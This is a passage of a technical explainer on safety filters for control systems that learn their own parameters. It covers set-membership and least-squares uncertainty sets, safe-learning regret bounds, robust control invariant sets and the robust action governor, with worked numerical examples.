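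The disturbance also affects how much a measurement shrinks the box. If the disturbance had been zero instead of −0.8, the update would have removed only about half a percent of the box. Measurements are most informative when the disturbance is close to its bound, because a wrong parameter pair then implies a disturbance beyond that bound.

*Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the first convergence rate for set membership in linear dynamical systems. If the disturbances are independent and come near their bounds often enough, as uniformly distributed ones do, the width of the set shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, where T is the amount of data, while the error bound for least squares shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. With a hundred times more data, the set becomes about a hundred times narrower, but the least-squares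 bound becomes only ten times smaller. In simulations of a Boeing 747's linearised flight dynamics, set membership produced uncertainty sets that were smaller than the 90% confidence regions from least squares and shrank faster.

Least squares tolerates unbounded disturbances, such as normally distributed ones, but its set contains the true pair only with a stated probability. Set membership requires a bound on the disturbance, and its set is then certain to contain the true pair. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) notes that this guarantee does not require the disturbance to be random or independent. Analyses of how fast the set shrinks usually assume both.

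Both methods need varied inputs to shrink the set, but the true pair stays inside it even without them. Liu and colleagues stress that their filter remains safe as long as the set contains the true parameters, even if the estimate never converges. Poor data only make the filter more conservative.

### Choosing the disturbance bound

Set membership is only as reliable as w_max. Li, Yu and colleagues defend the assumption of a bound by pointing to disturbances that are limited in practice, such as wind gusts on aircraft and heat exchange in buildings. Gruber and Althoff, in *Scalable Robust Safety Filter with Unknown Disturbance Set*, say that knowing the disturbance set is quite unrealistic when the dynamics are unknown. Both can be right, because believing that gusts have a limit is much easier than specifying it.

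An engineer who is unsure of the bound can choose a generous one. This keeps the true pair in the set, but Li, Yu and colleagues show that the set then stops shrinking at a size proportional to how much the bound is overestimated.

Estimating the bound from data is riskier. The natural estimate is the smallest w_max for which at least one pair fits every measurement. This estimate cannot exceed the true bound, because the true pair fits every measurement when w_max equals the true bound. With finite data it will usually be too small, and a set built on it may exclude the true pair. Li, Yu and colleagues correct this by adding a margin that shrinks as data accumulate. The corrected set contains the true pair only with high probability, so the guarantee is no longer certain.

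### Filters that learn while they run

Liu and colleagues' filter combines the two methods. It updates its set by set membership and computes a least-squares estimate, which it moves to the nearest point of the set if the estimate falls outside. It then corrects the input using the estimate and the largest error that the set allows. Liu and colleagues assume that the effect of the input is known exactly, so they don't address uncertainty in b, which is the harder half of the problem.

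In the car-following simulation, the nominal controller targets 30 m/s behind a car traveling at about 22 m/s, and the constraint is a time gap of at least 1.8 seconds. Without a filter, this controller violated the constraint. A filter with a fixed uncertainty set kept the gap, as did a robust predictive controller that also adapts its model, but both reacted later than the adaptive filter and had to brake harder from about seven seconds into the simulation.

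Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, avoid working with a set of parameters at all. Their filter predicts the next state from the least-squares estimate alone and tightens the safety limits to allow for the error. For a scalar system, each limit moves inward by

d β/√σ + √(2r/δ)

The first term covers the error in the estimated parameters. Here d bounds the size of the state and input together, β is a slowly growing factor similar to B, and σ measures the amount of data in the least explored combination of x and u. If the inputs vary enough, σ keeps growing and the first term goes to zero. The second term covers the disturbance, whose variance is at most r, and does not go to zero. If the filter finds an input that meets the tightened limits, the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

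The calculation is simple, but the tightening is severe. For δ = 5%, the second term is 6.3 standard deviations if r equals the true variance, whereas a normal disturbance would need only 2.24 for the same share of the failure probability. The first term is largest at the start. In the worked example with λ = 1, it is at least 3 before any data arrive, which is more than the distance from zero to either limit. No input is admissible at that point, so another controller has to collect the first data.

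Farokhi and colleagues offer two refinements. One uses the measured state instead of its largest possible size, which loosens the limits when the state is close to zero. The other estimates the disturbance's covariance from data, but the measurements used for this cannot also be used to estimate the model. They report no experiments, and their theorems cover one step at a time, without establishing whether an admissible input will still exist at the next step.

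Gruber and Althoff fit one linear model to data and, in the same optimisation, find the smallest box of disturbances that explains every training measurement, so they don't have to assume a disturbance bound. Errors in a and b then count as disturbance. The filter computes a safe set of states and a backup controller for this model. When a new measurement implies a disturbance outside the box, the program enlarges the box just enough to include it and recomputes the safe set.

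Gruber and Althoff tested this on an unstable system with three states, starting from 100 measurements. The initial box was slightly too small, and 38 of the next 100,000 steps triggered an update, most of them early in the run. Each update took 57 milliseconds on average, which fits within the 100 milliseconds between control steps. Updates took 145 milliseconds for a quadrotor model with six states and about a second, or ten control steps, for one with twelve. The backup controller acts during an update, but they state that there is no formal guarantee until the update is complete.

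### When the true parameters lie outside the set

The interval formulas return a valid-looking range even if the uncertainty set excludes the true parameter pair. The least-squares radius can't be used to detect this error, because it depends on the states, the inputs and the assumed size of the disturbance, but not on the prediction errors. It keeps shrinking even if the model fits badly.

Suppose that in the update above the engineer had set w_max to 0.5 when the true bound was 1. The measurement of 0.125 would then require 3a − 2.375b to be at most 0.625. For the true pair, a = 1.1 and b = 1, it is 0.925, so the update excludes the true pair. The remaining pairs form a triangle, and the largest input admissible under all of them at x = 3 is −1.23. If the nominal controller proposes −1, the filter applies −1.23 without raising an alarm and sends the system to an expected state of 2.07,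 which is outside the limits.

If the constraint is on the actual state, the wrong bound also leaves too little room for the next disturbance.

Data can expose such an error. If no pair fits all the measurements, at least one of the prior box, the disturbance bound, the linear model and the assumed sensor accuracy is wrong. In the example, suppose the system returns to x = 3 and the filter applies −2.375 again. No pair would fit both measurements if the disturbance this time were above 0.2, but some wrong pairs would still fit if it were below 0.2, and the error would go undetected.

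A program should therefore check after every update whether the set is empty, and use the backup controller if it is. For least squares, it can compare the prediction errors with the assumed spread of the disturbance. These checks may reveal that the set is wrong only after a violation, and passing them doesn't prove that the set is correct. Gruber and Althoff's updates have the same limitation, because the program can enlarge the box only after a disturbance has fallen outside it.

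### Parameters that change

All the methods so far assume that a and b are constant. A delivery drone that drops its parcel, or a car that drives onto ice, breaks this assumption. Set membership never restores a pair it has discarded, even if that pair later becomes the true one. Least squares averages old and new behaviour, and its radius can shrink around a value that was never correct.

If a parameter jumps outside the narrowed set, the system is in more danger than if the filter had kept the original set. Suppose the filter has narrowed a to between 1.05 and 1.15 and b to between 0.95 and 1.05, and a then jumps to 1.3 while b stays at 1. At x = 3, the largest input the filter allows is −1.526, which gives an expected state of 2.37. With the original set, the largest allowed input would have been −2.375, giving an expected state of 1.53. The next measurement contradicts the narrowed set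 only if the disturbance is above 0.63.

If the engineer can bound how fast the parameters drift, the program can widen the set by that amount before each update. Sudden changes need another approach, such as forgetting old data. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) uses a bank of candidate models, each with its own parameter values. At every step, the program adds up each model's squared prediction errors over a short window of recent measurements. It keeps the models whose total is within a tolerance of the lowest and requires the input to be safe for all of them. Once the window has moved past a change, data from before it no longer count, and a dropped model can return.

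A shorter window reacts faster but is more sensitive to noise. With a tolerance of zero, the filter limits inputs to the range that is safe under the best-fitting model, and with a large enough tolerance, to the range that is safe under every model in the bank.

In simulations with an unknown payload and sudden wind reversals, a quadrotor using the filter stayed safe and reached the goal from every random starting point. The adaptive and robust filters tested for comparison succeeded in 0 to 88% of cases. The program can evaluate up to 250,000 models inside the control loop. AL-Sunni and colleagues also tested it on a small drone that released a swinging payload and on a model race car on surfaces with different grip.

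The guarantee is weaker than these results suggest, since it holds if an admissible input exists and the filter has kept at least one model whose safety prediction is no more optimistic than the truth. AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that some tolerance always keeps such a model if the bank contains one, but the controller cannot compute the smallest such tolerance, so they choose the tolerance by experiment. Only keeping the entire bank is certain to work, and that discards what the filter has learned. Right after the system changes, most of the data in the window still describes the old system, so the filter may have dropped the model it now needs.

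## What the override costs a controller that is still learning

While the uncertainty set is large, a filter often changes inputs that were already safe, and each change slightly worsens performance. In two papers from 2024 and 2025, Schiffer and Janson work out the total loss when a controller must learn a and b while obeying the constraint from the first step. They find that overrides also provide information about a and b, which in some systems speeds up learning enough to offset the loss.

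### The problem and the comparison

The system is the scalar one from before, x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t), starting at zero. Each step costs

q x² + r u²

where q and r are known positive numbers. To keep the total low, the controller has to hold the state near zero without using large inputs. If a and b are known and the state has no limits, this is the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem. Its solution is a linear controller u = −Kx, and a formula gives K. Once the state has limits, no such formula exists, even for known a and b.

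The learning controller is given the cost, the distribution of the disturbance, the number of steps T, a starting box for a and b, and an initial safe controller. The expected state a x + b u must stay between D_L and D_U at every step. The probability of violating this constraint at any step of the run must shrink faster than 1/T as T grows.

Regret is the algorithm's actual total cost minus the expected total cost of the best controller in a comparison class that knows a and b. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average extra cost per step goes to zero. The value of a regret bound depends on the comparison class. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) compares its algorithm with the best safe linear controller, meaning the best u = −Kx that respects the limits whatever the disturbances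 are. Schiffer and Janson argue that this can be a very weak benchmark, for two reasons.

The controller u = −Kx has to satisfy both limits with a single number K. Suppose a = 1.1, b = 1, the disturbance never exceeds 1 in size, and the limits on the expected state are −0.1 and 2. The expected next state is m x with m = 1.1 − K, and the state can come close to 1/(1 − m) on either side of zero. With only the upper limit, K could be as low as 0.43. The lower limit requires K to be at least 1.01, so the controller must correct upward deviations just as strongly as downward ones, even though the upper limit leaves plenty of room.

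The other reason is that unbounded disturbances leave only one safe linear controller, K = a/b, which cancels the whole state at every step. In the example, with q = r = 1 and a normal disturbance of standard deviation 1, its cost is 2.21 per step. The best unconstrained controller has K = 0.70 and a cost of 1.77. If the limits are ±2, it would break them only when the state is more than 5.04 from zero, which happens about four times in a million steps. Clipping those few inputs makes it safe and leaves its cost almost unchanged. Over a million steps, the clipped controller's total cost is more than 400,000 lower than that of the best safe linear controller, so an algorithm could do much better than the safe linear controller and still do much worse than the clipped one.

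Schiffer and Janson therefore compare against the class of truncated linear controllers, which clip −Kx to the range that is safe under the true a and b. K runs from (a − 1)/b to a/b, so before clipping, the expected next state lies between the present state and zero. The class includes every safe linear controller, because clipping leaves those unchanged.

### The algorithm

The simpler of the two algorithms, from Schiffer and Janson's 2024 paper, works as follows.

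1. For the first T^(2/3) steps, it applies the initial safe controller and adds 1/log T or −1/log T at random.
2. It computes the least-squares estimate of a and b, and a radius ε that very probably exceeds both errors.
3. It treats the estimate as exact and finds the best truncated linear controller for it. This is certainty equivalence.
4. At every step, it clips the controller's input to the admissible interval for all pairs within ε of the estimate.
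5. When the amount of data has doubled, it returns to step 2.

In a run of T = 1,000,000 steps, the warm-up lasts 10,000 steps. The first round after it also lasts 10,000 steps, and each later round is twice as long as the one before. The run ends during the seventh round, so the algorithm computes only seven controllers.

The truncated controller can clip an input to respect the limits under the estimated parameters, and the safety filter can clip it further because the estimate may be wrong. Suppose the estimate is a = 1.1 and b = 1, the limits are ±2, K is 0.6 and the state is 5. The linear part of the controller gives −3. If the estimate were exact, the input would have to be lowered to −3.5 to respect the limits. With an uncertainty radius of 0.05, the filter lowers it to −3.95, a further change of 0.45. With a radius of 0.005, the further change would be only 0.04. This further change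 shrinks in proportion to the radius ε, and the regret bound depends on that.

### Why the inputs stay safe

Safety during the warm-up follows by induction, starting from a state of zero. If the last expected state was within the limits, the next actual state is in the region where the initial controller is safe, except with probability of order 1/T⁴. That controller leaves a margin of b/log T at each limit, equal to the most the random perturbation can use up. The sum of the failure probabilities over the warm-up is still very small.

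After the warm-up, the input is safe if the true pair lies within ε of the estimate and the interval of admissible inputs is nonempty. Schiffer and Janson prove that the probability that the true pair is ever farther than ε from the estimate shrinks faster than 1/T².

The proof needs a separate lemma showing that the interval is nonempty, because clipping does not guarantee safety when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound. The scalar calculation shows why the lemma is plausible. The interval is nonempty as long as the state is within a certain distance of zero, and that distance is inversely proportional to the uncertainty. After the warm-up the uncertainty is of order T^(−1/3), so the distance grows like T^(1/3). The state grows much more slowly, because if the last input was safe, the state is outside the limits by at most one disturbance, and disturbances above log²T are extremely unlikely.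 For large enough T, an admissible input therefore exists. That input is safe, so the same argument applies to the next step.

The "large enough" condition matters here. For T = 1,000,000, log²T is 191, but with limits of ±2 and a radius of exactly 0.01, the interval in the example is nonempty only up to a distance of 95. The proof allows for much worse disturbances than the run is likely to contain. The largest of a million normal disturbances with standard deviation 1 is about 5, so in practice the interval would stay nonempty at that radius.

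### Four sources of regret

The proof divides the regret into four parts.

The warm-up contributes an amount proportional to its length, up to logarithmic factors, because the initial controller may be far from the best one.

Estimation error raises the cost because the controller is optimized for slightly wrong parameters. Schiffer and Janson assume that an error of ε raises the expected cost per step by at most an amount proportional to ε, so the total increase over T steps is at most order Tε.

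Enforcing safety also contributes order Tε. Each time the filter allows for uncertainty, it changes the input by order ε, which shifts the next state by a similar amount. A further assumption is that a small shift raises the total cost of all later steps by at most a proportional amount, again up to logarithms. Without this assumption, one small correction could have lasting consequences, and the total cost of many corrections could not be found by adding up their individual costs.

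Randomness contributes order √T. Regret compares an actual cost with an expected one, and even a perfect controller would have good and bad runs.

The 2024 paper states these results for any family of clipped controllers that has one adjustable number K and satisfies the two assumptions about cost. Schiffer and Janson prove in the 2025 paper that truncated linear controllers satisfy both assumptions. The assumption about displacements is harder to prove for these controllers than for linear ones. Two runs with the same disturbances but slightly different starting states move closer together at most steps, but a controller built on wrong parameters can occasionally drive them apart, and the proof bounds how often this happens.

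The length of the warm-up sets the balance between these parts. A warm-up of n steps gives a radius of order 1/√n, so the regret is of order

n + T/√n + √T

A longer warm-up raises the first term and lowers the second. The two are equal when n = T^(2/3), and the total is then of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, three choices of n compare as follows for T = 1,000,000.

| Warm-up steps | Radius afterwards | Regret from warm-up | Regret from estimation error and overrides |
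|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 100,000 | 3,200 |

Over a million steps, a regret of 10,000 is an extra cost of 0.01 per step. A rate of √T would reduce the regret to 1,000, or 0.001 per step. No algorithm can achieve a better order in general, because very wide limits make the problem unconstrained, and the unconstrained problem has a known lower bound of order √T.

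Unconstrained learners reach √T regret because the cost of a linear controller is flat near its minimum, so an error of ε in the parameters adds only about ε² to the cost per step. A warm-up of √T steps gives an error of T^(−1/4), which adds about T · (T^(−1/4))² = √T over T steps. When a constraint keeps the controller from the input it would otherwise choose, the cost is no longer flat, and moving the limit by ε changes the cost in proportion to ε.

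Alternatively, the controller can keep learning after the warm-up. If the radius shrinks like 1/√t, a round that starts at step t and lasts t steps adds about t × 1/√t = √t to the regret. Each round adds about 1.4 times as much as the one before, so the sum over all rounds is only a few times the last term and is of order √T. A warm-up of √T steps is then long enough. But the controller must keep getting new information about a and b throughout the run without using random perturbations, which would add to the regret.

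### What an override reveals

Overrides can supply this information. Under u = −Kx, the data determine only a − bK, so they cannot separate two pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′) that give it the same value. If the filter changes the input by d, the two pairs predict next states that differ by

(b′ − b) d

In the earlier example at x = 3, the controller proposed −1.8 and the filter applied −2.375, so d is −0.575. The pairs (1.1, 1) and (1.16, 1.1) both predict an expected state of 1.5 for the proposed input. For the applied input, the first predicts 0.925 and the second 0.868.

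A difference of 0.06 is too small to detect in a single measurement if the disturbance has standard deviation 1. Averaging over about 300 such steps brings the standard error down to the size of the difference. In general, n overrides of typical size d reduce the error in b to about σ/(d√n), where σ is the standard deviation of the disturbance. If the filter overrides a fixed share of the steps and d does not shrink, the error after t steps falls like 1/√t, as the √T rate requires.

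The size d does not shrink to zero, even though uncertainty causes less and less of the override, because a truncated controller given the exact values of a and b still clips its linear part at the limits. Clipping makes the input a nonlinear function of the state, with one slope in the middle and another near the limits, and this change of slope makes it possible to estimate a and b separately.

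Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration". They use it to prove regret of order √T, up to logarithms, when the disturbance is large enough relative to the limits. One disturbance must have a fixed positive probability of carrying the state from the lower limit to the point where the controller reaches the upper limit. The same condition with the limits swapped also works. The simpler algorithm guarantees regret of order T^(2/3) for any disturbance whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

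A fixed probability can still be tiny. With a = 1.1, b = 1, K = 0.6 and limits of ±2, the controller reaches the upper limit at x = 4, so the disturbance would have to be at least 6. Every normal distribution can produce such a disturbance, but with standard deviation 1 the probability is one in a billion. The filter acts more often than that because the state seldom has to cross the whole distance in one step. Even with exact parameters, a truncated controller would clip its linear part about 500 times in a million steps. But most of these corrections are small, and together they would determine b only to within about 0.2. If the standard deviation were 3, clipping would occur in nearly a quarter of the steps and the controller would learn b quickly.

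### Small and large disturbances

If the disturbance is bounded and too small to push the state to the limits, the controller has few overrides to learn from. The 2025 paper's algorithm handles this by choosing between two methods. After a warm-up of √T steps (1,000 for T = 1,000,000), it compares the largest state the system can reach, D_U + w_max, with the state, calculated from the estimated parameters, at which the best unconstrained controller would start to break the upper limit.

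With q = r = 1 and limits of ±2, the unconstrained controller in the example reaches the limit when the state is 5.04. The limits hardly matter if the disturbance never exceeds 1, because the state then never exceeds 3, but they do matter if the disturbance can reach 4, because the state can then reach 6. The algorithm treats the disturbance as small if the largest reachable state exceeds the state at which the unconstrained controller reaches the limit by no more than a multiple of T^(−1/4). A normally distributed disturbance has no bound, so it always counts as large.

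For a small disturbance, the algorithm uses the best unconstrained controller for the warm-up estimate and never updates it. The filter still checks every input. An override requires the state to land in a narrow strip at the edge of what it can reach, and the width of this strip is of order T^(−1/4). The probability of an override at any step is of the same order, and so is its cost, because the state is barely past the point where the limit applies. Over the run, the overrides add

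T × T^(−1/4) × T^(−1/4) = √T

For T = 1,000,000, this is about 31,600 overrides, each of which adds about 0.03 to the cost, for a total of about 1,000. Estimation error also adds only order √T, because the unconstrained cost is flat near its minimum.

For a large disturbance, the algorithm works in doubling rounds and uses the free exploration. It picks the pair within the radius that has the largest a − bK, where K is the best value for that pair, rather than using the least-squares estimate directly. The resulting controller corrects deviations as weakly as the data allow, so the state reaches the upper limit more often. Schiffer and Janson show that at every step, either the filter is holding the input at its upper bound or the state has a fixed chance of rising by a fixed amount. The state therefore cannot stay away from the upper limit for long, and the number of overrides grows in proportion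 to time.

Together, the two methods give regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for every disturbance whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The filter adds little regret if it rarely acts. If it acts often, it produces data that reduce the regret added by each action.

### Results for several dimensions

Schiffer and Janson compare their rate with two earlier results for systems with several states and inputs, and both papers list the regret of each as order T^(2/3). One of these, *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Tu and colleagues, 2018), bounds the cost of the controller produced after a learning phase and leaves the cost during learning to future work, so it does not prove that regret rate. Its method computes a controller that is safe for every model in the uncertainty set, even with a given amount of random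 input added, then uses the resulting data to design a better controller. The gap between this second controller and the best one shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the length of the learning phase, apart from a term for the tighter constraints that uncertainty requires.

This extra term is the cost added when the best controller for the true system must also meet the tighter constraints. Dean and colleagues calculated it for a simulated system with two states, position and velocity. With model errors of 0.03 or less, the added cost was close to zero. With errors of 0.05 or more, no controller met the tighter constraints, so the bound on the cost did not apply. Safety was still possible at that level of uncertainty, since their method found safe controllers for the learning phase with errors of 0.1.

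Li, Das and colleagues prove a regret of order T^(2/3), for bounded disturbances and limits on both states and inputs. Their controller computes each input from estimates of recent disturbances and adds random noise for learning. If the noise had size η throughout, it would add about η to the regret per step, and the remaining uncertainty would add about 1/(η√T). The total is smallest at η = T^(−1/4), which gives a regret of order T^(3/4), or about 31,600 for a million steps. They reach T^(2/3) by adding larger noise for a short part of each episode and none for the rest.

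This algorithm has no filter to check each input, so it has to switch controllers carefully. Two controllers can each be safe and still violate a limit when one replaces the other, because the state carries the effects of the old one. The algorithm therefore moves gradually from one to the other through a third controller allowed under both uncertainty sets. Its episodes keep doubling in length with no fixed end, so it can run without T being specified in advance.

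A later paper, *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026), reaches √T regret in several dimensions by a different method. It assumes normally distributed disturbances and chooses how widely the state and input should vary instead of correcting individual inputs. Its algorithm finds the spread with the lowest control cost that is possible under at least one plausible model, then mixes it with the spread of a known safe controller until the limits hold despite the remaining uncertainty.

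The safety requirement is different because each limit must hold with probability at least 1 − δ at each step, not over the whole run. With δ = 5%, the actual state could break a limit in 50,000 of a million steps without violating the guarantee. Schiffer and Janson also allow the actual state to leave the limits, but whenever it does, they require the next input to bring the expected state back inside.

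| Work | States and inputs | Disturbance | Compared with | Result, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | several | bounded | best safe linear controller, with memory | cost gap after learning, mainly of order 1/√T |
| Li, Das and colleagues | several | bounded | best safe linear controller | regret T^(2/3) |
| Schiffer and Janson, 2024 | one each | tails no heavier than normal | best clipped controller in a one-parameter family | regret T^(2/3), or √T for large disturbances |
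| Schiffer and Janson, 2025 | one each | tails no heavier than normal | best truncated linear controller | regret √T |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | several | normal | best linear controller under the same probabilistic limits | regret √T |

### Limits of the results

Schiffer and Janson's restriction to one state and one input may be hard to remove. In a scalar system, a large enough input can bring any state back within the limits in one step. A system with several states may need many steps, and after a large disturbance there may be no input that satisfies the constraint. Schiffer and Janson expect their method to extend easily to systems where one step is always enough and the limits are symmetric, but they leave the general case open. Hutchinson and colleagues consider it unclear whether the approach extends beyond one dimension.

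The results also assume that the actuator has no maximum output. When uncertainty is large, the filter may require a stronger correction than a real motor or heater can deliver. Schiffer and Janson suggest choosing a controller that meets slightly tighter limits on both state and input, but have not worked out the proof. Their algorithms also require T in advance, because it determines the length of the warm-up. They expect that repeated periods of exploration, as in Li, Das and colleagues' algorithm, would remove this requirement.

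Truncated linear controllers are a better standard than safe linear ones, but they are not the best possible safe controllers. It is an open question whether a learner can come within √T, or even T^(2/3), of the best safe controller of any kind.

For an engineer, the hidden constants are probably the most serious limit. Over a million steps, the two rates differ by a factor of 10, but log T is 13.8, so one extra logarithm in the faster bound would cancel its advantage. The warm-up has the same problem because its perturbations are only 1/log T = 0.07 in size. With a disturbance of standard deviation 1, even 10,000 steps leave a typical error of about 0.14 in b. The shorter warm-up of 1,000 steps leaves about 0.44, more than the width of the starting range from 0.8 to 1.2 in the worked example.

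Neither paper reports simulations in its main text. The theorems show how regret grows with the length of a run, but not how long a run must be before the faster algorithm has the lower cost.

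## Keeping an admissible input available at every later step

The interval formulas only keep the next state within its limits, and there may be no safe input from that state.

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 10 m/s and its brakes can slow it by 4 m/s². It needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m to stop, or 15.6 m if the brakes may have only 80% of their full effect. A filter that works in steps of 0.1 s and checks only the car's next position doesn't brake until the wall is 1 m away, because the car covers 1 m per step. Full braking then shortens the next step by 2 cm, and the car hits the wall at more than 9.5 m/s.

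The constraint has to cover speed as well as position. If the distance to the wall is at least v²/(2 × 3.2), the car can still stop with the weakest brakes. A filter with this constraint overrides a driver who keeps going at 10 m/s once the wall is less than 16.6 m away, because one more step at that speed would leave less than the 15.6 m needed to stop.

### An input limit in the scalar example

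In the worked example, a lies between 0.9 and 1.3 and b between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose that the actuator can deliver only inputs between −2 and 2, and that the disturbance never exceeds 1 in size. At x = 3, the filter needed an input of −2.375 to bring the expected state back to 2, but this actuator can go no lower than −2. With an input of −2, the expected state can be as high as 2.3 and the actual state as high as 3.3. If the input stays at −2, the state can reach 3.69 one step later and 4.20 the step after that.

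For positive x, the worst case is a = 1.3, b = 0.8 and w = 1. Even with the actuator at full strength, the next state is then

x(t+1) = 1.3 x(t) − 0.8 × 2 + 1 = 1.3 x(t) − 0.6

Subtracting 2 from both sides gives

x(t+1) − 2 = 1.3 (x(t) − 2)

A state above 2 can therefore move 30% further from 2 at every step, whatever the filter does. The same is true below −2.

If the state starts between −2 and 2, the filter can always keep it in that range. To leave room for the disturbance, the expected next state must stay within ±1. At x = 2, an input of −2 gives expected next states between −0.6 and 1. At smaller positive x, the upper bound on the input is above −2, so the actuator can meet it, and the lower and upper bounds do not cross until x = 2.38. So [−2, 2] is the largest interval in which the filter can keep the state.

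For an actuator limit u_lim and a_hi above 1, the same calculation puts the edge of the interval at

(b_lo u_lim − w_max)/(a_hi − 1)

If a is known to lie between 1.05 and 1.15 and b between 0.95 and 1.05, the edge moves out from 2 to 6. If a is known to be exactly 1.1 and b exactly 1, the edge is at 10. Estimating the parameters more precisely therefore enlarges the region in which the controller may operate.

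Looking further ahead also makes the filter intervene earlier. It now changes the nominal controller's proposed input, −0.6x, when x exceeds 1.22 instead of 2.44.

### Robust control invariant sets

The interval [−2, 2] is a robust control invariant set. A set S of permitted states has this property if, for every state in S, at least one allowed input keeps the next state in S for every parameter value in the uncertainty set and every possible disturbance. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses such sets for linear systems with disturbances. The filter then requires every possible next state to lie in S.

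If the first state is in S, such a filter has an admissible input at every later step. By definition, every state in S has at least one admissible input, and whichever one the filter applies, the next state is also in S. The result follows by induction. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) defines it for controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every cycle, as the property that if the problem has a solution at one cycle, it also has one at the next.

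Fikri's margin between the largest and smallest admissible inputs, by contrast, measures only the current step. It is negative at x = 3, which correctly shows that no input is admissible, but by then it is too late to prevent this.

### The backward recursion

Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems*, compute the largest robust control invariant set with a standard recursion. It begins with all permitted states, K₀. Each round then removes the states from which no allowed input keeps every possible next state in the current set:

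K(i+1) = {x in K(i) : some allowed u keeps every possible next state in K(i)}

If a round removes nothing, every remaining state has an input that keeps it in the set, so the set is invariant. On a finite grid this must happen eventually, because every earlier round removes at least one cell.

The result is also the largest invariant set, because the recursion removes no part of any other invariant set S of permitted states. S lies inside K₀. If S lies inside K(i), each state in S has an input that keeps the next state in S and therefore in K(i), so the next round does not remove that state.

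Suppose the permitted states in the scalar example are those between −5 and 5. A state x stays in the set after a round if 1.3x − 0.6 is no greater than the current upper edge, so that edge moves from 5 to 4.31, then 3.78, then 3.37. After i rounds it is at 2 + 3/1.3^i, which approaches 2 but never reaches it. Stopping after ten rounds gives a set with its upper edge at 2.22. This set is slightly too large, because from 2.22 the state can reach 2.28, which is outside the set.

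The recursion can also remove every state. With permitted states between −1.5 and 1.5, the edge moves to 1.19, then to 0.45, and the next round leaves no states. The actuator is strong enough in this example, but the disturbance and the parameter uncertainty together spread the next state over a wider range than the limits allow, so no filter can guarantee safety with those limits.

An engineer can also work outward, starting with a small invariant set and repeatedly adding the states from which some input is certain to lead into it. If the first set extends to ±1.8, the edge moves to 1.85, then 1.88, and approaches 2 from below. Every set along the way is invariant, so the program can stop at any time.

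S remains valid if the uncertainty set shrinks during operation, because an input that works for every pair in the old set also works for every pair in a subset of it. The recursion is also conservative because it allows the parameters to change at every step, even if they are constant.

### The Robust Action Governor

*Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) extends the action governor to systems with both uncertain parameters and additive disturbances. The dynamics may follow different linear rules in different regions, as with a spring that softens when stretched, and the permitted region may contain obstacles.

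The governor uses a vertex argument to check all parameter values at once. For a fixed x and u, the expected state a x + b u is linear in a and b. Every pair (a, b) in the uncertainty box is a weighted average of the four corners, so its expected state is the same weighted average of the expected states at the corners. If those four states lie in a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), every weighted average of them does too. At x = 2 and u = −2, the expected states at the corners are 0.2, −0.6, 1 and 0.2. All are within ±1, so the input is admissible for the whole box. However, the number of corners doubles with each additional independent parameter, reaching 1,024 for ten.

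*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of the governor that handled only additive disturbances, so it had to treat parameter errors as part of the disturbance. In the scalar example, the engineer would use the midpoints a = 1.1 and b = 1. With the state and input both limited to ±2, errors in a and b can shift the next state by up to 0.8, which raises the disturbance bound from 1 to 1.8. The filter could still keep the state within [−2, 2], but at states inside that interval it would allow a much narrower range of inputs. At x = 1 it would allow only −1.3 to −0.9, whereas the corner check allows −1.58 to −0.375.

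At each step, the governor minimises

(u − u_nom)ᵀ S (u − u_nom)

where the positive-definite matrix S (unrelated to the invariant set) weights the different inputs. For every corner of the uncertainty set and every disturbance, the next state must lie in the safe set. The program handles the disturbance by shrinking the safe set by the distance that the disturbance can move the state.

A safe set with obstacles is not convex, so the vertex argument does not apply directly. One corner could pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, while a pair between them hits it. Li and colleagues therefore divide the safe set into convex pieces and require all possible next states to land in the same piece. They select the piece with a yes-or-no variable for each one, which makes the task a mixed-integer quadratic program. The method is safe but slightly conservative because it rejects inputs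 whose possible next states are spread over two adjoining pieces.

Li and colleagues compute the safe set offline with the backward recursion. Their proof of recursive feasibility covers infinitely many rounds of this recursion. A state that remains in the set after every round has a suitable input for each round, but the input might differ between rounds. If the sets of suitable inputs are closed and bounded, they have at least one input in common, and that input keeps the state in the limiting set. In practice the computation must stop after a finite number of rounds, k. Unless the recursion has converged by then, the resulting set guarantees only that some inputs can keep the state safe for k steps.

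### Landing a sliding tray softly

Li and colleagues test the governor on a simulated tray that carries tools to a workstation 5 m away. A spring pulls the tray back, a damper slows it, and a magnet can pull it forward with up to 10 newtons but cannot push back. The tray and its load weigh between 0.5 and 1.5 kg, and an unpredictable force of up to 1 newton acts on them. The uncertain mass changes the effects of the magnet, spring and damper together, so the uncertainty set has only two corners, the lightest tray and the heaviest.

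The tray may travel at up to 5 m/s. Over the last 1.7 m there is a further limit of 0.5 m/s plus 2.95 m/s for each remaining metre. (The paper prints this slope with a minus sign, which would leave no permitted speed 1 m from the station.)

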